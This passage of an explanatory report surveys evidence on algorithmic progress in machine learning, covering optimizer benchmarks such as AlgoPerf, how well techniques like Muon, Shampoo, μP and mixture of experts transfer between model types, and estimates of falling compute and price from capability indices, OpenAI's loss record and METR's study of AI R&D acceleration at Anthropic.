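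Dahl and colleagues also suspect that Adam has an advantage on popular networks because their designers trained them with Adam. An optimizer that would work well on other designs may perform poorly on the ones that became popular.

### The first competition

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its two tracks. In one, entrants supply a single range of settings for all tasks, and the organisers try five settings from that range on each task and keep the fastest. Distributed Shampoo won this track, taking 28% less time on average (a 1.4-fold speedup) than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW called NAdamW. In the other track, entries must work without any tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW won, taking 8% less time than that track's baseline.

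Unlike AdamW, Shampoo treats a layer's weights as a matrix and takes account of how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together. If G is the gradient matrix, it adds up GGᵀ over time to get L, adds up GᵀG to get R, and updates the weights in the direction

L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4)

If both sums contain only the current gradient, this reduces to UVᵀ, the update that Muon approximates. Muon is therefore close to a version of Shampoo that keeps no history beyond its averaged gradient. SOAP, a related method, uses L and R to rotate the gradient into new coordinates, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the result back.

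Schedule-Free AdamW doesn't require planning when to lower the learning rate. It keeps the learning rate steady and uses a running average of the parameters as the final model.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the changes in training time relative to each track's baseline, calculated from the published times:

| Task | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW, no tuning |
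|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | −57% | −30% |
| Image classification, vision Transformer | −53% | −28% |
| MRI reconstruction | −35% | −32% |
| Advertisement clicks | −31% | 0% |
| Speech, Conformer | −13% | +3% |
| Translation | −7% | +12% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | −5% | +35% |
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | target missed | target missed |

Shampoo saved time on all seven tasks where it reached the target, so the technique transfers, but the size of the gain varies widely. It halved the training time for the vision Transformer but saved only 7% for translation, even though the translation model is also a Transformer.

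Shampoo won by performing consistently across the eight tasks, although it was the fastest entry on only two of them. On translation, it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry reached every target, and only one reliably trained ResNet-50 to its target, even though that network is among the most studied in the field. Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the rankings with one task left out at a time, and the winners changed in only one case, so the overall result depends little on any single task.

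### One configuration for nine tasks

The organisers have since added a ninth task, a language model trained on educational web text, and moved to newer chips. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives results, dated September 2026, for 13 entries in the track that allows only one set of settings for all the tasks. An improved version of Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching six of the nine targets. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a very long memory of past gradients. But its entrant had set the long memory to switch on gradually over 500,000 steps, far longer than any training run, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

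An AdEMAMix entry that did use the long memory came twelfth. It reached the language model's target in 30,600 steps, compared with 47,000 for NAdamW, but it reached only two other targets. Researchers who tested it only on language, where it had also ranked highly in earlier benchmarks, would have greatly overestimated its general usefulness.

Muon came sixth and reached four targets. In another experiment in the 2026 report, Kasimbeg and colleagues separated the effect of each optimizer from that of its settings by trying 100 settings of each on all nine tasks. The score was the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, so higher is better. For runs that fell short of a target, they estimated the time by extrapolation.

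| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |

Muon was about 30% faster than NAdamW with separate tuning for each task, but about 6% slower with shared settings. Muon's advantage carries over to different kinds of model, but its best settings differ between them, so a developer who moves Muon to another kind of model without retuning it may find no benefit.

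The code also affects the results, though less. Two teams entered Muon, one using Google's JAX software and the other using PyTorch. The PyTorch entry scored 0.42 and the JAX entry 0.28. Kasimbeg and colleagues swapped parts of the two entries one at a time and traced about four-fifths of the difference to settings. The rest came from PyTorch itself and from dividing Muon's extra calculations among the chips instead of repeating them on each one. The JAX version of the improved Schedule-Free AdamW reached the language model's target in a third of the allowed time, but the PyTorch version missed it.

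The choice of targets also adds some noise to the rankings. If every target were 12% easier, Muon's PyTorch entry would rise from sixth place to first. But that change would affect the tasks very unevenly, making the advertisement task almost trivial and barely affecting the language model.

### Learning rates carried from images to text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, tested more directly whether settings transfer. They tuned the learning rates of 23 optimizers on a small vision Transformer, ViT-S, then used the same rates to train ResNet-50 and a language model with 60 million parameters. They adapted other settings, such as weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), to each network.

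| Optimizer | ViT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | Language model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 78.3% | 78.0% | 12.4 |
| Kron | 77.3% | 75.2% | 12.6 |
| Lion | 76.3% | 75.6% | 13.8 |
| LAMB | 75.9% | 77.6% | 13.6 |
| AdamW | 75.2% | 76.3% | 13.4 |
| SGD | 64.4% | 75.9% | failed |

Six optimizers beat AdamW on ViT-S. Of those six, four also beat it on ResNet-50 and two on the language model, but only Muon beat it on all three. Success on one image classifier therefore only weakly predicted success, even on another image classifier.

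Some of these failures were due more to the settings than to the optimizers. In the table, LAMB does worse than AdamW on the language model, but with a learning rate five times higher its perplexity falls to 12.3, slightly better than Muon's. Plain Adam had a perplexity of 615, probably because of the strong weight decay used for the language model. Adam differs from AdamW only in how it applies weight decay, and researchers trained the original Transformer with it.

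SGD came within half a percentage point of AdamW on ResNet-50 but fell 11 points behind on ViT-S, and the language model's training collapsed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on Transformers to large differences in gradient size between layers, which a single step size can't accommodate. An adaptive optimizer therefore helps little in an older image classifier but a lot in a Transformer, whether it processes pictures or text, so in this case the network's design predicts the gain better than the type of data does.

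### Muon and SOAP on diffusion models

Most optimizer comparisons, including AlgoPerf, leave out diffusion models. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) tested seven optimizers on four diffusion tasks in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*. For each optimizer on each task, they tried 50 or 100 settings in shortened runs, then did three full training runs with the best setting. Lower is better for every score below.

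| Task | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (bits per character) | 1.815 | 1.813 | 1.807 |
| Molecules written as text (perplexity) | 2.072 | 2.069 | 2.066 |
| News sentences (perplexity) | 68.2 | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| Photographs of faces (FID) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 10.5 |

On Wikipedia text, the differences between optimizers were within the variation between runs. On molecules, both newer optimizers reliably beat AdamW, but by less than 0.3%. Muon had a large advantage on news sentences, though these runs were only 3% of the usual length for the task. On faces, both newer optimizers did worse than AdamW. Muon's result there may understate how well it can do, because the best settings were at the edge of the range Bolatov and colleagues searched.

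They also measured how similar the rankings of all seven optimizers were between tasks, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The rankings were most similar for Wikipedia text and photographs of faces, at 0.71, and least similar for molecules and news sentences, at −0.14, even though both of those last two tasks use sequences of tokens and nearly the same kind of diffusion. Much of this may be chance, because there were so few tasks and some optimizers differed so little. But the results don't support the idea that a technique transfers best between models with similar data and objectives.

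The ranking also depends on the score. On faces, SOAP had the lowest prediction error of the seven but only the fourth-best FID. Muon added only 0.6% to the operations per step but doubled the time per step, because it processes many small matrices, which use the chip inefficiently. Counting only operations would miss almost all of this extra time.

Other results for Muon on diffusion models vary widely. In the SR-DiT experiments on ImageNet, it did far worse than Adam. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that Muon and SOAP ended with 18% lower loss than AdamW on a model of fluid flow. *CMuon* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW in half as many steps on HunyuanVideo 1.5, a video generator with 8.3 billion parameters.

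The most thorough test at large scale comes from Meta. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, trained generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters on 100 million captioned pictures, using AdamW and Muon for the same number of steps. They scored the pictures with a relative of FID that uses DINOv2's features:

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
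| 1.3 billion | 53.9 | 46.1 | 15% |
| 4 billion | 51.4 | 41.6 | 19% |
| 9 billion | 41.3 | 34.0 | 18% |
| 15 billion | 40.2 | 33.5 | 17% |

With Muon, the 4-billion-parameter model almost matched the 9-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. Since both were trained on the same number of pictures, this is a compute-equivalent gain of a little over 2. But nearly all of the gain disappears when measured in time. Judging from Li and colleagues' timings, a step of the smaller model with Muon takes 2.35 units, while a step of the larger one takes 2.46 units, not counting AdamW's own calculations. To shorten the step, Li and colleagues run Muon's slow calculation on every third step and a faster substitute on the others, which cuts the smaller model's step to 1.88 units with almost no loss of quality.

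These results make it unlikely that Muon is inherently unsuited to image generation, so SR-DiT's poor score more likely came from its settings. Muon can still fail unexpectedly. *Beyond Adam* (2026) compares optimizers on networks that predict the forces between atoms. SOAP beat AdamW both on liquid water and on a solid made of several elements. Muon beat AdamW on the solid but did consistently worse than AdamW on water, and the paper doesn't explain why.

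### Do the gains survive larger models and better baselines?

Many published gains shrink when researchers tune the older method properly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall, Ma and colleagues found that several claims that Muon doubles training speed relied on weak comparisons. One comparison used a very low learning rate for AdamW, and another never let the learning rate fall to its final value. SOAP's claimed 1.4x speedup held up better, at 1.2x to 1.3x in models with 300 million and 520 million parameters. Weak comparisons can also make a new method appear to carry over to a second kind of model when nobody has tuned the old method there. Bolatov and colleagues note that developers of text diffusion models had copied AdamW's settings from one paper to the next without comparing alternatives.

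The evidence on scale is mixed. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimizers' advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as language models grew. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives losses at three sizes that suggest a steadier gain:

| Parameters | AdamW's loss | Muon's advantage | SOAP's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.370 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
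| 350 million | 3.040 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| 760 million | 2.847 | 0.041 | 0.056 |

Muon's advantage in loss over AdamW narrows slightly as models grow, but increasing a model's size also lowers loss by less when the model is already large. By a rough interpolation between AdamW's results, switching to Muon at any of the three sizes lowers loss by about as much as adding 15 to 20% more parameters.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that the optimizers SOAP and Muon still beat AdamW in language models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. The advantage was clearest with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. SOAP was unstable with such large batches, so they first had to modify it.

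One possible reason for the disagreement is that the best settings change with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes consistent gains for this family of optimizers to rules for adjusting their settings as models grow. If so, an optimizer tuned on a small model and scaled up without such adjustments would show a shrinking advantage because its settings no longer suited the model. In Li and colleagues' image generators, the improvement was as large at 15 billion parameters as at 1.3 billion, which is also evidence against a general rule that such gains shrink as models grow.

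### The Transformer outside language

Researchers designed the Transformer for translation. By one estimate, its compute-equivalent gain in language modelling was roughly tenfold. In other kinds of model, the gain has depended on how much data is available.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) applied the Transformer to image classification in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cutting pictures into patches and treating each patch as a token. When trained on 300 million pictures, their vision Transformer matched the average performance of convolutional networks on five tests with 2 to 4 times less compute. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so it starts out treating nearby pixels as related, while a Transformer has to learn this from examples.

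AlgoPerf's targets are consistent with that. For models trained on ImageNet alone, AlgoPerf sets almost the same accuracy target for ResNet-50 and the vision Transformer, but allows the Transformer 29% more time. The effect of the design within one family of model therefore ranged from a fourfold gain to a small loss, depending on the dataset.

DiT showed that a Transformer could replace the usual convolutional network in image generation. DiT-XL/2 has a better FID than the convolutional LDM-4 and uses slightly more operations per prediction, but the two models had different training lengths and settings, so the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is unclear. Its main benefit may be indirect, because it let image researchers borrow methods from language models, such as the rotary position encoding that helped SR-DiT.

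Speech provides the closest parallel to the scaling experiments in language. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict upcoming sound in recordings of speech. Loss followed smooth scaling laws for both designs over about a hundredfold range in model size and in data, and fell faster for Transformers. This suggests the Transformer's advantage grows with scale in sound as it does in text. But the models learned to predict audio, not to transcribe it, so the experiment didn't measure how much compute a Transformer saves in a working speech recognizer.

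Practical speech systems often mix designs. AlgoPerf's speech recognizers include DeepSpeech, which is built around LSTMs, and the Conformer, which combines a Transformer's attention with convolutions. The Conformer's target word error rate is 8.6%, compared with 12.0% for DeepSpeech, and its time limit is 18% longer. The convolutions may account for some of the difference in error targets.

### Mixture of experts in pictures

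The tokens in a mixture-of-experts model don't have to be pieces of text. In experiments on large language models, Tian and colleagues found an efficiency gain of about sevenfold. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme and colleagues (2021) replaced some layers of a vision Transformer with experts that each process some of the image patches. Their models matched the best dense ones while using as little as half the compute to classify images.

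Shi and colleagues (2025) did the same for image generation in *DiffMoE*. A diffusion model's work varies with the noise level, so they let the router compare tokens from images with different amounts of noise and give more computation to the harder tokens. Their model beat dense models that used three times as many parameters per token.

All three families benefit, but the figures of seven, two and three measure different things. The language figure is for training compute, the classification figure is for running the finished model, and the generation figure is for active parameters. In language models the gain also grows with compute, and the image models were much smaller, so a language model and a classifier of the same size might show similar gains. No experiment has compared them.

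### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a network usually changes as the network gets wider, so developers can't tune a small model and use the same learning rate on a larger one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Tensor Programs V* with a rule called μP. It adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that a training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. With Adam, for example, a hidden layer that becomes four times wider gets a quarter of the learning rate. The best base learning rate then stays about the same, so a developer can find it on a small model.

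Yang, Hu and colleagues derived a rule for reusing a small model's training settings in a larger one. They tuned the settings on a language model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. The rule's derivation uses no facts about language, and they confirmed that the rule also works for ResNet image classifiers.

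Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the rule to choose the learning rate for DiT-XL/2, an image-generation model (*Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*). The model trained 2.9 times faster than the original, with the same network and objective. Peebles and Xie, who developed the original, had not tuned its learning rate, so most of the gain may come from tuning it at all. If so, papers that use the original DiT as their baseline overstate their savings by up to about threefold.

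The rule saves compute that developers would otherwise spend on tuning large models or waste by not tuning them. This kind of gain is hard to compare between families because it depends on how well developers chose their settings before.

### Modifications that didn't carry over

A technique can fail to transfer even within one family of models. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried dozens of published changes on a single Transformer, keeping its size or compute roughly constant. They trained it on web text and tested it on tasks such as question answering, summarization and translation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

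The exceptions included SwiGLU and similar activation functions, RMSNorm, and mixture of experts. Most of the useful changes were either minor or originated in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. They conjecture that many gains depend on details of the implementation, because an inventor tunes a new method together with the surrounding code and the benefit disappears when someone else moves the method into different code.

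Narang and colleagues kept the baseline's settings instead of tuning each modification, which puts new methods at a disadvantage. Muon's results in AlgoPerf show how large that disadvantage can be. But a method that needs extensive tuning for every new use saves less compute than its inventor reports, because the tuning takes compute too.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al., 2023) tested several methods meant to speed up language model training, such as skipping layers and choosing more informative examples. The gains vanished when the baseline had the same compute and its learning rate decayed fully. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one changed with scale, so a modification that helps at one size can fail to help at another.

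Some of the changes that held up in Narang and colleagues' test did not help outside text. SwiGLU and RMSNorm gave small gains in the MIT ablations of language models but made almost no difference to SR-DiT's FID. Noise can easily hide gains this small in either kind of model.

### General methods and specialized ones

A natural explanation for these results is that techniques transfer if they exploit something most neural networks have in common, rather than something specific to one type of data or one training objective.

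| What the technique exploits | Examples | Where it has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights arranged in matrices | Shampoo, SOAP, Muon | Language, image classification, image and video generation, molecules |
| Inputs that need different processing | Mixture of experts | Language, image classification, image generation |
| How signals grow with a network's width | μP | Language, image classification, image generation |
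| Gradual denoising | Choice of noise levels, step distillation | Image and text diffusion |
| Properties of text | Tokenizers, text filters | Language |
| Features of pictures learned by another network | REPA, REG | Image generation |

The broad pattern holds. A better text tokenizer can't help train a classifier on photographs, and a better choice of noise levels can't help an ordinary language model, which has none. Methods that make better use of chips also tend to spread widely, since all these networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but they save time or money rather than operations.

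The sorting works less well for predicting which general methods will help, or by how much. Muon needs only weight matrices, which nearly every network has, but it beat AdamW on a solid and lost to it on water. Shampoo cut the time by 53% on one Transformer and 7% on another. A general method can also depend on a detail of the network. The first version of Schedule-Free AdamW trained ResNet-50 poorly because batch normalization collected its statistics at one set of parameters, while the finished model used another. Correcting this made training stable, but it still didn't reach the target.

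Some techniques that look specialized also turn out to be general. In 2017 the Transformer looked like a method for translation, and a cautious forecaster would have said it depended on the structure of sentences. Rotary encoding began as a way to represent word order, and image models now use it to represent the positions of patches. Researchers developed step distillation for images, which are continuous data, and later adapted it to text, which is discrete. People could tell that these techniques were general only after someone had tried them on other kinds of model.

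## Compute, price and loss records of released models

AlgoPerf and the ablation studies hold nearly everything constant except the method under test, but they use far smaller models than the ones companies sell. Developers of released models change the algorithms, data and compute budget together, and often keep the details secret. Outsiders can still track how much compute or money it takes to reach a given test score. These records reflect every kind of improvement, including those made after pretraining, and most of them show faster progress than the fits to perplexity scores did.

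### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark rarely stays useful for more than a year or two, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Anson Ho, who led the study of perplexity scores, got around this with a different team. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 language models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting a formula to 1,324 test scores:

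score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the image-classifier fit, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

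A second formula relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so k estimated from a single line through all of them would include some of the methods' benefit. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k separately within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The four models they used from each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. This avoids part of the bias that Whitfill found in the earlier fits, but it relies on very few models.

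The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year, halving in less than five months.

The result depends heavily on which generation supplies k:

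| Source of k | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50 |

A low k gives a fast rate, as a low exponent does in the perplexity fits. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress and 50 means a halving every two months.

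Other choices change the estimate less. The yearly fall is about ninefold if the trend follows the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable ones. Including distilled models gives about fivefold. All of these figures assume that k stays the same over time, meaning that better methods help equally at every scale. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers make that doubtful, but there were too few models to test it.

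### The least compute at each level

Aaron Scher of MIRI measured the fall in compute more directly, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median rate was a 16-fold fall in compute a year. A weighted average on a log scale gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. At these rates, the compute needed to reach a given score halves about every three months and every two months, respectively.

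The rates vary widely between score levels. Compute fell about twofold a year at a score of 50 and 30,000-fold a year at 45. Both rates come from short periods, the first from two models released five weeks apart and the second from six models released within seven months. The median is a better summary than the weighted average, which depends heavily on the rate at 45. Without that level, Scher's figures and weights give about 25-fold a year instead of 57-fold, and also leaving out the next-fastest level, a score of 25, gives 17-fold.

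A critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If so, any efficient model that later matched them would appear to show a huge improvement. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought this was a large change from removing one or two models.

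The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the data exclude many proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well. If the data had included OpenAI's o1, it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it may have used less compute. Grok 3 might then not have been in the data, and the later fall would have looked smaller. Developers may catch up with Grok 3 at a quite different rate than with the best GPT or Claude model, and an average of the two rates doesn't describe either.

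Scher's best guess, after considering other evidence, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a similar fall, of about 13-fold, at one high score. But the critic expected real progress to be slower than that forecast suggests, because newer models are more likely to be trained with particular benchmarks in mind and to have seen the test questions. Some of the scores for older models are also estimates by Artificial Analysis, made by an unclear method. But the median was almost the same when Scher used only models released since July 2024.

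### Prices

Estimates of training compute are often guesses, but companies publish their prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues collected the costs of running language models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Part of that reduction comes from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms, and part may come from companies cutting their profit margins to win customers. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining reduction was about threefold a year.

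| Measure | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most capable models | 6× | 5 months |
| Training compute, models with the best methods | 9× | 4 months |
| Training compute, catch-up (median) | 16× | 3 months |
| Training compute, catch-up (weighted average) | 57× | 2 months |
| Price of a given score | 5 to 10× | 4 to 5 months |
| Price of a given score, algorithms only | 3× | 7½ months |

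The price of an answer is roughly the price per token times the number of tokens. A smaller model is cheaper to run because it does fewer operations per token, even if it took as much compute to train as the larger model it replaces. Developers can deliberately make this trade by training a small model on far more text than would minimize its training compute. Prices then fall even though training takes no less compute, so the last two rows of the table can't confirm or refute the first four.

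### Savings that don't come from pretraining

Distillation lowers both the recorded compute and the price. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP and then uses that model's answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the small model matches the large one's score, a record of training compute shows a 20-fold improvement, but the two runs together took 5% more compute than the large one alone. Users still benefit because the small model is cheaper to run.

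Steven Byrnes argues that distillation accounts for most of the fall in the cost of running models at a given level of capability. If he is right, the fall would slow down if companies stopped training better teacher models. His claim is hard to test because companies don't always disclose that they have distilled a model, and even leading models may be partly distilled. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have distilled o3 in part from GPT-4.5. Their estimate barely changed when they included the models known to be distilled, but this is at most weak evidence against Byrnes, because the estimate concerns training compute and its uncertainty is far larger than the change. Restricting the data to open models, as Gundlach and colleagues did with prices, doesn't remove the effect of distillation either, since developers of small open models often train them on a larger model's output.

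Post-training can also raise a model's score while leaving its pretraining as it was. Kaplan's comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index that Epoch AI built with the Rosetta Stone method, gives the clearest evidence. IT之家 reported these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
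| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

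On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3 has 2.51. With k at 0.168, closing that gap of 0.74 through scale alone would take about 80 times as much training compute. By this formula, o3's methods were therefore about 80 times as efficient, before accounting for any extra compute OpenAI used to train it, even though its pretraining loss was only 0.002 lower. Reinforcement learning is an algorithmic improvement too, so the estimate isn't wrong. But it covers much more than the perplexity fit did, so the two rates don't measure the same quantity at different times.

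Part of o3's advantage also comes from writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses compute that is not counted in the training record. Scher accepts that comparing ordinary models with reasoning models may be improper for this reason.

The benefit of these methods seems to depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models on four measures. On three, capabilities jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. A rate measured on mathematics and programming tests may therefore be too high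 for other uses of the same models.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 the loss fell below 0.8, and it was about 0.76 for the model that began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

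Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. Progress was uneven in the first period. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the first line would give in three and a half years, and then nearly stopped falling. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. By this measure, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

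OpenAI attributes the acceleration only in small part to automated research, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more specific explanation that doesn't require automation. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem. A model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined the research accumulated over those two years, and larger runs followed within months because OpenAI already had compute it had been unable to use. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it into the future. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless a better one is found.

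The losses alone are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, because the efficiency gain G and the compute C appear only as a product in the scaling law L = E + A·(G·C)^(−b). Suppose the floor E is zero, b is 0.05, and loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Effective compute, G·C, has then grown about tenfold. The developer may have used ten times as much compute with the old methods, used the same compute with methods ten times as efficient, or increased both compute and efficiency slightly more than threefold. Distinguishing these cases requires each model's training compute, which OpenAI did not publish alongside the losses.

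The floor, meaning the part of the loss that no model can remove, is also unknown. If it were 0.5, the same fall would take the removable part from 0.40 to 0.30, and with the same exponent, effective compute would have grown about 300-fold instead of tenfold. In practice, a researcher who assumed a higher floor would also fit a larger exponent, which would bring the two answers closer. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor for its code, and expects that as models approach that floor, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

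Changes in training data are a third explanation. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, whether or not it learns more efficiently. Patel and Han avoided using loss in their own study for this kind of reason. OpenAI similarly says that the training of GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability.

Some commentators also question the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions but each is harder, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the figures show, and the plateau was less flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The held-out collection is also small.

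One comparison between companies avoids some of these problems. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If both companies also published their training compute, outsiders could begin to compare how efficient their methods were.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much better data, from a single company. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and records of algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 staff. As quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall,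 they judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

They were confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, which makes the finding more informative about methods than the loss record is. If compute contributed as much each year as before while total progress nearly doubled, everything else must have contributed more than twice as much as before. "Everything else" includes data, reinforcement learning and reasoning as well as pretraining efficiency, and index points can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without a value for k. The study therefore gives no yearly factor to compare with the sixfold or 16-fold estimates.

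METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused most of the current acceleration, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. METR bases this partly on interviews and informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, since the reported 12-fold increase in productivity accompanied only a doubling in the pace of progress. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

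In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the simplest explanation may instead be that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's progress showed no similar change until late 2025, when its speed also roughly doubled. This timing would explain why Anthropic sped up but not necessarily why it stayed fast. In METR's own explanation, AI accounts for a growing share of the speedup over time.

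The 2024 change also appears in the Rosetta Stone data, where the best models improved by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. But the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Two changes of slope, each seen in a handful of models, are weak evidence for a new long-term rate.

### Image generators

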